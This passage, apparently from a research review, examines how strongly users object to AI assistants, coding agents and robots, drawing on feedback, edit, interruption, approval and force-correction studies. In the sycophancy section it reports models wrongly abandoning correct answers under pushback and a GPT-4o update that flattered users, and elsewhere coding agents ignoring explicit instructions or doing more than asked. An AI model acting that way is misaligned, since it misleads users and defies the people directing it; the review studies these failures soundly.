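Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tried to measure satisfaction by removing the categories and asking the model to find passages that showed how satisfied the user was and score them from 1 to 5. The model found 693 passages, none of which matched the feedback the researchers had identified by hand. It often chose the user's original request, which came before any answer. A current model would probably be much better at finding the passages, but checking its scores would still require people to say how much they had minded, which the conversations don't include.

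The extracted feedback was somewhat useful for training. The researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters on about 8,400 praised answers, and a human judge preferred it to the untrained version in 77% of comparisons. Most of the improvement probably came from training on conversations of any kind. With GPT-4 as the judge, the model won 78% of comparisons after training on praised answers and 75% after training on randomly chosen ones. Adding complaints to the training raised the win rate to 79%.

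*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) reported less encouraging results. The researchers labelled 109 conversations by hand, drawn from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, another public collection. When GPT-4o-mini labelled every user message after the first, it found 36% of the feedback, and 61% of what it flagged was correct. In the WildChat sample, 85 of the 86 messages labelled from the fifth turn onward contained feedback. Complaints are so common at that stage that making one is weak evidence of how much the person minds.

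Praise was also a questionable guide to quality. Some users praised the model for answering improper requests, apparently to encourage it to go further.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether the content of complaints could improve a model. They had a stronger model write new answers to questions whose original answers had drawn complaints. They gave it the complaint in one condition but not in the other. They then trained smaller models on 20,000 of these answers. The table shows the scores of one smaller model, Vicuna-7B, when the complaints came from WildChat.

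| Training | MT-Bench (short questions) | WildBench (longer, harder questions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| New answers written without the complaint | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| New answers written with the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Using the complaints helped on the short questions, but on the harder ones it left the model worse than before training. The researchers suggest that learning to guess unspoken wishes may make a model follow clear instructions less closely.

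Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that the way researchers evaluate answers hides the value of feedback. They took good answers to 500 difficult questions and introduced small but harmful errors. One error made a database command delete every user instead of only inactive ones. A small model repaired 42.7% of the damaged answers without feedback and 77.9% with it. On real complaints, the figures were 26% and 53%.

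In the real cases where only the answer written with feedback had fixed the problem, an AI judge preferred that answer 54% of the time when the small model had written it and 34% of the time when a larger model had. A judge this inaccurate could make useful feedback look worthless. But the evidence from real complaints is weaker than the evidence from the planted errors, because human reviewers and the AI often disagreed about whether a real problem had been fixed. Cohen's κ, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was 0.24 for the real complaints and 0.81 for the planted errors.

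None of this research distinguishes mild complaints from serious ones. "That's wrong" goes into the same category whether it refers to a misspelled name or a command that would wipe a database.

### Asking people how much better an answer is

Developers of language models have tried to record strength by asking for it. The usual way to train a reward model, which scores answers, is to show people two answers and ask which is better. For Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, people also said whether their choice was significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better. Meta turned these labels into a margin, m, in the training loss:

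loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

Here r is the score the model gives an answer, and σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−x)). Suppose the model scores the chosen answer 1 point higher than the rejected one. With no margin, the loss is −log σ(1) = 0.31. If the person strongly preferred the chosen answer and the margin m is 1, the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.69. The difference in scores would then have to grow to 2 to bring the loss back to 0.31, so training pushes the scores further apart when the preference is stronger.

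Meta found that the margin made the reward model more accurate when one answer was clearly better, but that a large margin made it less accurate when the two answers were similar. It dropped the margin for Llama 3 in 2024, saying that the benefit shrank as the data grew. It still used the labels to discard pairs that people had rated as nearly equal.

Nvidia's *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) uses the strength differently, by multiplying the loss by it:

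loss = −s × log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The strength s runs from 1 to 3. For a score difference of 1, the loss is 0.31 for a slight preference and 0.94 for a strong one. The model therefore learns more from getting a strong preference wrong, without being required to separate the scores by a fixed amount. In Nvidia's comparison, this weighting worked better than a margin.

Both methods assume that "significantly better" means the same thing to everyone, but people use such scales differently, as they did with Wilde and colleagues' sliders. The raters are also usually paid to compare answers, and may feel differently about a bad answer than someone who has just lost an afternoon's work to it.

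### Counting the words people change

When someone edits a draft that an assistant has written, they show what they wanted and spend effort doing so. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, treat that effort as a cost for the assistant to reduce:

total cost = Σ edit distance(draft, edited version)

The edit distance is the smallest number of tokens (words or parts of words) that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. Their method, CIPHER, works in four steps:

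1. After someone edits a draft, a language model writes a short description of the preference that would explain the changes, such as "bullet points, informal".
2. The system stores the description alongside a numerical representation of the task.
3. When a new task arrives, it retrieves the descriptions from the most similar past tasks and combines them.
4. It adds the result to the assistant's instructions, so the assistant itself needs no retraining.

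Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on 200 summary tasks and 200 email tasks, with GPT-4 simulating the user. Compared with an assistant that learned nothing, CIPHER cut the total edit distance by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. In a small test where three people edited a mixture of 20 summaries, CIPHER's drafts needed an average total of 211 tokens of edits, compared with 98 for a system that already knew the preference.

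Edit distance is a sensible measure of effort but a poor measure of disapproval. One error that Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted in their 2026 study changed "True" to "False" in an instruction to install software only if "is_admin == True". This would let ordinary users install the software and lock administrators out. Fixing it requires changing one word, while turning a harmless paragraph into bullet points might require changing 60. A system that used edit distance to measure disapproval would treat the formatting change as 60 times as serious as the error.

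A better interpretation, based on the noisily rational model, is that if someone changes 60 words, the improvement was probably worth at least that much effort to them. If they change one word, it was worth at least a second's work, but it could have been worth any amount more. A large edit is therefore some evidence of a large value gap, but a small edit hardly shows that the gap is small.

CIPHER could go wrong in this situation. If the edit distance is at or below a set tolerance, the system assumes its current description of the preference was right and keeps it. With a tolerance of five tokens, it would treat the correction from "False" to "True" as confirmation that its description was right. That may be reasonable for learning someone's writing style, which Gao and colleagues designed CIPHER to do, but it would be dangerous in a coding agent.

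People may also edit text they have no real objection to. When GPT-4 simulated the user, it changed every draft it was asked to edit, even those that already matched the preference, so the researchers had to ask it first whether any edit was needed.

### How often people object to coding agents

Coding agents write and run software with varying supervision, and their users object often. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. Developers interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. In another 45.7%, they pushed back by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something had failed. Because objections are this common, most are presumably routine.

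In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find 16,118 episodes of pushback in 20,574 sessions, including some from an earlier version of SWE-chat, and to classify how serious the underlying problems were. The model classified 90.5% of the episodes as ones where the developer lost only effort or trust. It classified another 8.4% as causing damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 episodes as causing damage that was hard to reverse.

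These figures are less reliable than they look. Two experts who classified the severity of 100 episodes agreed on 71% of them, and the model matched their final verdict on only 64%. If the model labelled about 90 of those episodes "effort or trust only", as it did overall, then at least 26 of those labels were wrong. The model didn't necessarily miss serious harm in these cases, because the experts may have decided that there was no damage or that the log didn't show any. But these disagreements suggest that even careful readers struggle to judge severity from a conversation.

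Damage is also different from disapproval. In 38% of the episodes, the agent had broken an explicit instruction, for example by asking for confirmation after the developer had told it not to. This might make the developer furious without harming the software, especially if the agent keeps doing it.

*SWE-WhatIf* (2026), a study that simulates users of coding agents, instructs its labelling language model to weigh the content of a message against the agent's latest actions, and not to rely only on how angry or polite the message sounds. A polite question that casts doubt on the agent's choice therefore counts as pushback. This should help the model recognise calm objections, but the labels record only the kind of pushback, not its strength.

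### Why people interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how often people interrupt Claude Code, its coding agent. People who had used it for about 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. New users more often approve each action in advance, so they have less reason to interrupt. Experienced users more often let the agent work without asking and step in when something goes wrong, so their higher rate of interruption doesn't show that they like the agent less. The share of sessions in which people let it run with no manual approval rose from about 20% among newer users to more than 40% among those with 750 sessions.

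Anthropic also had its Claude model sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. The most common were:

| Reason for interrupting | Share |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The person had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The person wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| The person changed the requirements | 5% |

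The bottom three rows add up to 19%, so about a fifth of interruptions may involve no objection to the agent's work. Some interruptions in the top row may not either, since a person who supplies missing context may be correcting their own omission. A system that deducted a point for every interruption, as Luo and colleagues' robot does, would sometimes penalize an agent because it had already given enough help.

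The absence of an interruption is even harder to interpret. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted over 45 minutes, and few people watch an agent continuously for that long.

### Approvals that mean very little

Many coding agents ask permission before they run a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. But they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. A plan gives people more to disagree with, but they probably also read it more carefully.

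To test how carefully people read permission requests, a research company hired 1,053 professional testers, who believed they were taking part in an ordinary coding study. One request in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

If nearly all commands in ordinary use are safe and the testers behaved like ordinary users, an approval is only 1.1 times as likely for a safe command as for a dangerous one (97% against 86.4%), so it is almost no evidence that the person is happy with the command. Under the same assumptions, a refusal is about 4.5 times as likely for a dangerous command as for a safe one (13.6% against 3%). The testers weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic published the results to justify replacing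 most permission requests with an automatic check. Still, the results are a strong reason not to train an agent to treat every approval as praise.

The automatic check became the default for new sessions on several Claude Code plans in August 2026. It will presumably leave systems with fewer refusals to learn from and make interruptions a more important source of information.

### Learning from what people keep

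Some companies train models directly on whether people accept their suggestions. In September 2025, the company behind the code editor Cursor described how it did this for Tab, a feature that suggests the programmer's next edit. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the probability of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

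0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only when the estimated chance that people will accept it is above 25%. Cursor reported that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

This reward works well for deciding when to make a suggestion, but it doesn't measure how much anyone minded a bad one. The model loses 0.25 if the programmer rejects a clumsy variable name, and the same amount if the programmer rejects a line that deletes a customer's records. If the programmer accepts the dangerous line without noticing the problem, the model gets 0.75.

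Keeping an agent's code is an uncertain sign of approval. In Baumann and colleagues' data, 59.4% of the code that agents produced survived into the developers' saved versions, and the figure was 65% when the agent wrote practically all the code. The researchers say the higher rate could mean that the code was better or that developers examined it less. The second explanation is plausible because those sessions also introduced more than three times as many security flaws per line as sessions in which people and agents wrote code together.

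Developers also undo an agent's work because it is convenient. In the episodes that Tang and colleagues could see being resolved, developers took over 5.5% of the time overall, but 13.3% of the time when the agent had done more than they asked. The researchers suggest that clicking "undo" is easier than explaining in writing what to reverse. An undo that the developer doesn't mention leaves no trace in the conversation, so researchers who study only the text will miss many of the objections that are easiest to make.

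### What swearing measures

On March 31, 2026, Anthropic accidentally published about 512,000 lines of Claude Code's source code. According to Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear*, developers found that Claude Code searched users' messages for profanity, insults and phrases such as "this sucks". It matched patterns of text and did not use a language model to do this. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, confirmed the practice. Tangermann's *Claude Leak Shows That Anthropic Is Tracking Users’ Vulgar Language* quotes him as calling it one of the signals the company uses to see whether people are "having a good experience", and saying the results appear on a dashboard.

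Developers who examined the code said that a match only marked the message as negative and had no effect on how Claude responded. "This sucks" and a paragraph of abuse would therefore get the same mark. The marks can show whether frustration is rising from one release to the next, but not how strongly one person objects to one action. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology also raised the concern in *Scientific American* that a company may collect such information for one purpose and later use it for another.

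A Cursor user had half-jokingly proposed something similar on the company's forum. *Swearing as the Best Model Quality Metric* suggests a live graph of swearing for each model. If the rate rose for every model at once, the problem would probably be in Cursor itself. A sample report in the discussion gives an average of 0.37 "f-words" per prompt, with a standard deviation of 0.75. With that much variation, detecting a 50% rise with reasonable confidence (two standard errors) would take about 135 prompts before a change and another 135 after it, even if every prompt were independent. Swearing could be a useful measure when averaged over many people, even if it is almost useless for interpreting a single message.

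A harsh message may also reflect what happened earlier in the conversation, so the error that prompts it might be no worse than the first. In *Emotional Strain and Frustration in LLM Interactions in Software Engineering* (2025), engineers described becoming frustrated when they rephrased a request or corrected the model and it still repeated its errors.

*What Characteristics Make ChatGPT Effective for Software Issue Resolution?* (2025) quotes a developer whose conversation with ChatGPT was going badly: "the zip file name is wrong dimwit". A wrong file name is usually a small fault, so the insult would be a poor guide to the fault's importance. Developers in the study wrote longer prompts in unhelpful conversations. The extra length may reflect mounting effort, or the problems may have been harder to begin with.

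### When a forceful objection is wrong

Someone can object strongly and be mistaken. This hardly matters when a person holds a robot's arm to correct how high it carries a mug, because they know how high they want it. But people also correct chat assistants on matters of fact, and a model that learns to satisfy them may give up a correct answer.

Language models often back down when a user objects only mildly. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues responded to a model's correct answers to factual questions by saying they didn't think the answer was right and asking whether it was sure. One model, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. In *Are You Sure?* (2023), Laban and colleagues mildly challenged ten models on classification tasks. The models changed their answers 46% of the time on average, and their accuracy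 fell by an average of 17%.

*SycEval* (2025) varied how the user argued. Its simulated users might just say that an answer was wrong, claim to be experts, give reasons, or cite a source that supported their position. Across three commercial models, objections changed a wrong answer to a right one in about 44% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in about 15%. Objections with citations were the most likely to make a model abandon a correct answer. The appearance of evidence made those objections persuasive, since the users didn't sound any angrier.

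All three experiments used models that developers have since replaced, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current systems. They also didn't test whether capitals or insults make a model more likely to give in. In an experiment that came closer to testing persistence, described in Platformer's *The scientific case for being nice to your chatbot*, researchers gave models an impossible number puzzle and told them eight times that their solution was wrong. Google's Gemini and Gemma models tended to respond with the most extreme expressions of frustration and apology. But the objections were correct, since the puzzle had no solution, and the researchers measured the tone of the replies rather than whether the models gave in to a false claim.

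Training on user ratings can make the problem worse. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but small trials with users looked positive, and OpenAI released it.

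A user may give an answer a thumbs-down because they think it is false or because they didn't want to hear it. A model that learns only from the ratings can reduce both kinds of thumbs-down by agreeing with people more. Weighting each rating by how strongly the person felt would not solve this problem, and it could give the most influence to people who are angry and wrong.

A system therefore needs separate estimates of how much a person minds and how likely they are to be right. Suppose an assistant is 90% sure of an answer, and people object to 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. When someone objects, the probability that the answer is right falls to:

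(0.9 × 0.1) ÷ (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 60%

That is a good reason to check the answer again. Suppose the person objects in capitals, as do half of the objectors who are right and half of those who are wrong. The probability stays at 60%, because capitals are equally likely in both cases. They may still show that the matter is important to the person, which would justify a more thorough check.

The calculation applies only to claims that can be true or false. In an example from Don-Yehiya and colleagues' 2026 paper, someone asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. They can't be wrong about what they want, however mildly they say it. But if they insist in capitals that ordinary wheat pasta contains no gluten, the assistant should still tell them it does.

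## How people and circumstances change the signal

People rated the same step by a virtual dog differently depending on what the dog had done earlier, and a robot's record may affect physical corrections too. In Wang and colleagues' shape-placing experiment, the robot arm, left alone, would have succeeded in 25% of its 64 attempts for half of the 60 participants and in 75% for the other half. The researchers also varied how clearly the arm's motion revealed its target. The arm took short, direct paths for a third of the participants, exaggerated its movement towards the target for another third, and headed for other holes first for the rest.

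### Expectations of a good robot

The researchers expected people to trust the competent arm more, and so to let it stray further before stepping in, miss more of its failures and make fewer needless corrections. They also expected people to intervene earlier and more accurately when an arm's motion was clearer, but found no evidence for or against this.

People corrected the competent arm sooner than the incompetent one, contrary to the prediction about trust. When the arm exaggerated its motion, people first corrected the competent arm after 13.6 seconds on average and the incompetent one after 14.8 (p < 0.0001). At that point, the competent arm had 16% of its path left and the incompetent one had 4%. Direct paths showed a similar pattern. The competent arm had also diverged less from the right goal when people stepped in.

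Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt. If so, a system that treats early corrections as strong disapproval would infer stronger disapproval of the competent robot's errors, even though both arms made the same kinds of error. Another possible explanation is that people save effort by letting an arm they expect to fail carry the shape most of the way, then pushing it the last few centimetres. In Wang and colleagues' later timing study, which used corrections from 120 people, participants often waited until the end of the task to intervene.

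The published results on accuracy also contradict the predictions:

| | Incompetent arm | Competent arm | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures that people did not correct | 11.3% | 2.8% | < 0.0001 |
| Successes that people corrected anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% | 0.0171 |
| Uncorrected attempts that would have failed | 4.1% | 7.1% | 0.0220 |

These percentages can't all be right. Each person with the incompetent arm saw 48 attempts that would have failed and 16 that would have succeeded. If people missed 11.3% of the failures, they each let about 5.4 through, along with nearly all 16 successes. Failures would then make up about 26% of the uncorrected attempts, not 4.1%.

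The figures are consistent if the top and bottom rows were swapped, perhaps because a calculation divided by the wrong totals. People would then have missed 4.1% of the incompetent arm's failures and 7.1% of the competent arm's, as the researchers first predicted. The number of corrections supports this explanation, because people corrected the incompetent arm 1,411 times, and the total would have been below 1,300 if they had missed 11.3% of its failures.

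The middle row may have the same fault. Its figures could be the share of corrections that were unnecessary, which tends to be higher for a robot that rarely needs correcting. If so, the counts imply that people needlessly corrected roughly 6% of each arm's good attempts.

The timing results don't depend on these percentages. However, the researchers acknowledge that they may have exaggerated the statistical significance of the timing results by treating all 1,950 corrections as independent, although each person made many of them.

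The predicted link between effort and precision appeared but was weak. The rank correlations in the six groups ranged from 0.01 to 0.18, and a correlation of 0.18 accounts for about 3% of the variation. For the competent arm, none was higher than 0.07, which is too small to distinguish from zero with this much data. Effort was measured as torque added up over time, so a long, gentle push could count as much as a short, hard one.

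### How strong a push feels to the person pushing

People also misjudge their own force. Shergill, Bays and colleagues (2003), in *Two Eyes for an Eye*, had six pairs of people take turns pressing on each other's left index finger. A motor started each exchange by pressing on one person's finger with 0.25 newtons. The researchers told each person to press with the same force they had just felt, and neither knew the other's instructions. The force grew by an average of 38% per turn and had risen by 3.2 newtons after eight turns.

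The researchers think this happens because the brain predicts the sensation a movement will cause and reduces what the person feels accordingly. To test this, they asked 12 other people to match a force from the motor by pressing on their own finger through a sensor. They consistently pressed too hard, but were much more accurate when they used a joystick to control the motor. The researchers estimate that a force feels about half as strong when people apply it themselves.

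Someone who tries to push a robot only as hard as it pushed them may therefore push harder than they intend. A person using a joystick may not, so a system shouldn't assume that the same force means the same thing from a direct push as from a joystick. The effect could be larger or smaller with a robot, because the experiment tested what people felt in the finger that received the force, whereas someone pushing a robot's arm feels the force in the hand that pushes.

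*Divisive attenuation based on noisy sensorimotor predictions accounts for excess variability* adds that the brain's predictions are noisy. Under its model, forces that people apply to themselves should feel more variable from one attempt to the next, so a person could push with different strength on two occasions while intending the same thing.

### Age and disability

Wolpe, Ingram and colleagues (2016), in *Ageing increases reliance on sensorimotor prediction through structural and functional differences*, repeated the matching task with 322 adults aged 18 to 88. When participants pressed directly, 98% used too much force, by an average of 1.2 newtons. When they used a slider that controlled the motor, the average excess was 0.05 newtons. Older people overshot more when pressing directly (the correlation with age was 0.27), partly because they were less sensitive to differences in force.

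Older people also hold things more tightly. In *Preserved cerebellar functions despite structural degeneration in older adults*, de Witte, Matthijs and colleagues (2026) measured how hard people gripped an object that needed only 1.18 newtons to keep it from slipping. They also timed people deciding whether a letter was normal or mirrored.

| Age | Average grip | Average time to choose |
|---|---|---|
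| 20–35 | 2.73 N | 0.78 s |
| 55–70 | 4.57 N | 0.97 s |
| Over 80 | 6.05 N | 1.40 s |

The grip figures include only 14 young adults, but the difference between them and the over-80s was statistically significant. An 85-year-old who grips a robot's arm twice as hard as their grandchild may just be making sure it doesn't slip. Muscles also weaken with age, so the same person's hardest shove may be gentler than the grandchild's. Multiplying every force by one number for age would not correct for both effects. A system that treated slow refusals as mild would also underestimate the oldest people's objections.

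Disability can affect force for reasons unrelated to the robot. *Using Human Ratings for Feedback Control* (2019), a paper on rehabilitation robots that help people walk, warns that torque and power readings from impaired patients may reflect the impairment rather than the quality of their gait. Leaving out those readings changed the results only slightly. A tremor could similarly make a calm correction look abrupt.

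### Polite objections

People also soften what they say for social reasons. In *Politeness* (1987), the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson argue that everyone has "face", a wish for other people's approval and for freedom from interference. Complaints and requests threaten the listener's face, by an amount that depends on three things:

weight of the threat = social distance + listener's power over the speaker + size of the imposition

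As the weight increases, people move from a bare command to a friendly or apologetic request, then to a hint, and finally to saying nothing. The theory has no units, but scores from 0 to 5 can illustrate it. Suppose a new warehouse employee thinks the manager's robot has mislabelled a whole day's orders. The distance is 3, the power is 4 and the imposition is 5, because someone will have to relabel everything. The total is 12, so the employee might say, "I wonder if it's worth checking the labels." When the manager tells an old colleague that one box is upside down, the scores are 0, 0 and 1, so the manager can just say, "Turn that round."

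The mild phrase therefore expresses the more serious objection. The value gap isn't one of the three terms, and a large gap may make the wording softer, since serious faults often take more work to fix. The theory makes an exception for emergencies, when people drop politeness and shout "Watch out!", so blunt wording can still signal urgency.

Linguists have disputed how well the theory fits every culture. It also describes conversations between people, and someone alone with a chat assistant may see no need to protect its face. They might still choose their words carefully if its developer were in the room. A change from how someone usually speaks in front of the same listeners is probably better evidence of how strongly they disapprove than the wording alone.

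### What calibration can remove

Calibration applies the same idea to force, by comparing each push with the same person's other pushes. The system subtracts the person's average and divides by their standard deviation (SD), which measures how much their pushes vary:

calibrated force = (force − person's average) ÷ person's SD

Suppose Dana's pushes average 4 newtons with a standard deviation of 1, and Emil's average 10 newtons with a standard deviation of 4. An 8-newton push from Dana is 4 standard deviations above her average ((8 − 4) ÷ 1 = 4), which is far outside her usual range. The same push from Emil is half a standard deviation below his average ((8 − 10) ÷ 4 = −0.5), so it is slightly gentler than usual for him.

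Calibrating each person's pushes against their own average makes sense if Emil is just stronger or rougher than Dana. But Emil may push hard because his robot is worse and carries his mug too high every day. Calibration would then remove the disapproval the system was supposed to measure. Everyone's calibrated average is 0, so the system would rate Dana's and Emil's average disapproval as equal, however bad Emil's robot is.

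A model can instead estimate the person and the situation together:

force = person's usual force + effect of the situation + noise

More pushes from Emil on his own robot won't separate his usual force from the effect of his robot, because the model could add 5 newtons to the first, subtract 5 from the second, and make exactly the same predictions. To separate them, the model needs data from a situation that both people have faced.

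Suppose Dana and Emil each correct the same staged error on the same arm several times, and Dana averages 4 newtons and Emil 5. Emil's habits then explain only 1 newton of the 6-newton difference between their everyday averages, and his robot explains the other 5. Subtracting that 1 newton makes his 8-newton push equivalent to 7 newtons from Dana, which is 3 SDs above her average. The same push had looked mild when it was compared only with Emil's own everyday pushes.

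A new user poses a different problem because the system has few pushes to go on. *Wrist movement classification for adaptive mobile phone based rehabilitation of children* (2024) describes an exercise app that sets its thresholds for speed and range of motion from a child's first five movements, then adjusts them based on the most recent ten. That suits exercises that should stay challenging, but with disapproval, five pushes on a bad morning could set the norm too high, and a norm that kept adjusting could hide a gradual decline in the robot's performance.

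A hierarchical model copes better with small samples. It starts from the average for all users and moves towards the person's own average as evidence accumulates:

weight on the person's own average = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ² ÷ n)

Here τ is the standard deviation of usual force across people, σ is the standard deviation of one person's pushes, and n is the number of pushes so far. If τ is 2 newtons and σ is 4, the average of a person's first two pushes gets a weight of 4 ÷ (4 + 8), or one third. If users average 6 newtons and a newcomer's first two pushes average 10, the estimate of the newcomer's usual force is about 7.3. After 20 pushes, the weight on the newcomer's own average rises to 83%. Distinguishing a person who usually pushes hard from a robot that performs badly still requires data from situations that several people have shared.

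### Learning a person's style from shared mistakes

Schrum, Hedlund and Gombolay (2021), in *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings*, showed 34 people the same 12 recorded drives in a simulator and asked them to steer as they thought the car should go. The car didn't respond to the steering wheel, so everyone faced the same situations. A path planner calculated the right steering at every moment, so the researchers knew how far off each person was.

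Their system, MIND MELD, represents each person's style with a short list of numbers called an embedding. A neural network uses the embedding and the person's steering just before and after a given moment to predict their error:

d = person's steering − right steering

The system subtracts the predicted error from the person's correction. If someone turns the wheel to 1.5 and the network predicts they overshot by 0.5, the system uses 1.0. On a drive left out of training, this improved people's corrections by 63%.

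The embeddings correlated strongly with whether people steered too far or not far enough (−0.69) and whether they steered too early or too late (0.70), but not significantly with personality, driving experience or trust in automation. This is a reason not to assume that someone who overcorrects distrusts the machine, although a study of 34 people could easily miss a modest link.

Schrum and colleagues' method compares people's actions with a correct answer. A path planner can calculate the correct steering, but nothing can calculate how much someone should mind a spilled drink. Researchers could get closer to a correct answer by using mistakes with known costs, as in the proposed test with cheap and expensive objects. The method also assumes that people keep the same style across tasks, which may not be true when they are angry or in a hurry.

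In *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction* (2019), the robot keeps a set of probabilities for how the current user teaches and updates them as it observes the user's actions. *Reciprocal MIND MELD* (Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and Gombolay, 2023), a later version of MIND MELD, has the robot use what it has learned about a person's style to help them teach better. This coaching could make corrections easier to learn from, but it might also reduce the differences in force that could show how much people mind.

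Some models can infer what a new person wants without being calibrated to that person. Wang compared six models on people whose corrections were in the training data and on people whose corrections were not. Five inferred the goal about equally well for both groups. The sixth, adapted from Korkmaz and Bıyık's MILE, was significantly worse for new people. The other five learned from comparisons that give the same result whether a person corrects gently or roughly, so they could learn what people wanted without learning how strongly they wanted it.

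### A serious fault or a harsh person

People face a similar problem when they see someone punish somebody else. A harsh punishment might mean that the act was very wrong, or that the punisher is harsh or biased. Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in *What people learn from punishment*, propose that observers work out both at once. Their model assumes that a punisher weighs three consequences of each possible punishment:

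value = a₁ × (benefit to the punisher) + a₂ × (effect on the target) + a₃ × (fit between punishment and wrong)

The benefit is negative if punishing leaves the punisher worse off. The weights represent the punisher's selfishness, bias for or against the target, and concern for justice. Observers see only the punishment and use it to update their beliefs about all three weights and how wrong the act was.

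To control what people believed beforehand, the researchers invented societies with unfamiliar rules. In one story, an authority catches someone "daxing" and can take away all, half or none of their "jats". In the first study, with 358 participants, when the story described the authority as caring about justice, a harsher punishment made people think the act was more wrong. The effect was about half as large when the story said the authority didn't particularly care about justice. When people already believed the act was harmless, they mostly changed their minds about the authority, who seemed less just and more biased.

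In a second study, with 535 people, a punishment was better evidence of wrongdoing when it came from the target's ally than from a competitor. By the same logic, a shove should be more informative from someone who is usually gentle with the robot.

More evidence doesn't always lead observers to agree. In the last study, one group began by believing that daxing was wrong and another that it was harmless. Both groups then saw the authority punish it harshly four times. At the end, their ratings of how wrong daxing was still differed by 2.0 points on a seven-point scale, and their ratings of the authority's concern for justice had come to differ by 1.7 points.

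A robot could go wrong in the same way. Suppose it assumes these probabilities of a shove:

| | Gentle person | Harsh person |
|---|---|---|
| Mild fault | 10% | 60% |
| Serious fault | 60% | 90% |

If the robot starts with even odds on whether the fault is serious and whether the person is harsh, one shove raises the probability of a serious fault to 68%. If it instead starts out 90% sure that the fault is mild, one shove raises the probability of a serious fault to only 19% and the probability that the person is harsh to 81%. If the person shoves it for the same fault on four separate occasions, those figures rise to 40% and 93%, so the robot still rates a mild fault as more likely than a serious one.

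Knowing how the person reacts to other faults would help. If the robot had seen them correct other mistakes gently and was already 90% sure they were a gentle person, the same four shoves would raise the probability of a serious fault to 61%.

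## What a system should do with an uncertain estimate

Suppose someone lightly pushes a robot's arm as it carries a full mug past a laptop. The robot has to decide whether to comply now, whether to ask what the person meant, and how much to change its behaviour on later trips. It should base the decision to comply mostly on what could go wrong in the next few seconds. A lasting change requires knowing what the person objected to, which a single push may not show. The robot should ask only if the answer could change what it does.

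### Carrying on, stopping or asking

Some assumed costs make the choice concrete. If the objection is serious, carrying on costs 100, because the coffee ends up in the laptop. If it is mild, carrying on costs 2. Stopping costs 5 either way. Asking costs 3, which covers both the interruption and whatever the robot does once it has the answer. With p as the probability that the objection is serious, the average cost of carrying on is:

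100p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 98p

At p = 5%, this comes to 6.9. Asking is then the best option and carrying on the worst, even though the robot is 95% sure that the person hardly minds. Carrying on is worse than asking whenever p is above about 1%, and worse than stopping whenever p is above about 3%.

A gentle correction is weak grounds for carrying on. Suppose one objection in five is serious, and mild objectors are four times as likely as serious ones to push gently. A gentle push then lowers the probability of a serious objection from 20% to about 6%. For it to fall to 1%, mild objectors would have to be about 25 times as likely as serious ones to push gently, and no experiment has shown that gentleness is nearly that informative.

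Different costs can reverse the result. The table keeps p at 5%.

| Situation | Carry on | Stop | Ask | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original costs | 6.9 | 5 | 3 | Ask |
| A serious mistake costs only 20 | 2.9 | 5 | 3 | Carry on, narrowly |
| The person is busy, so asking costs 6 | 6.9 | 5 | 6 | Stop |
| Any pause is dangerous and costs 50 | 6.9 | 50 | 50 | Carry on |

The bottom row might describe a car in fast traffic, which should keep going until it can stop safely.

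The total penalty for asking is easy to underestimate, because the robot still has to act on the answer. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) compare the penalty for asking a question with how much the answer should improve the decision. With the original penalties, a robot that can't ask does best by stopping, which has a penalty of 5. If it could learn the truth without interrupting anyone, it would stop for serious objections and carry on for mild ones, for an average penalty of 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 2 = 2.15. The answer is therefore worth 5 − 2.15 = 2.85. If interrupting the person adds 0.85, the total is the 3 assumed above. If the interruption alone adds 3, the total is 5.15, so the robot should stop without asking.

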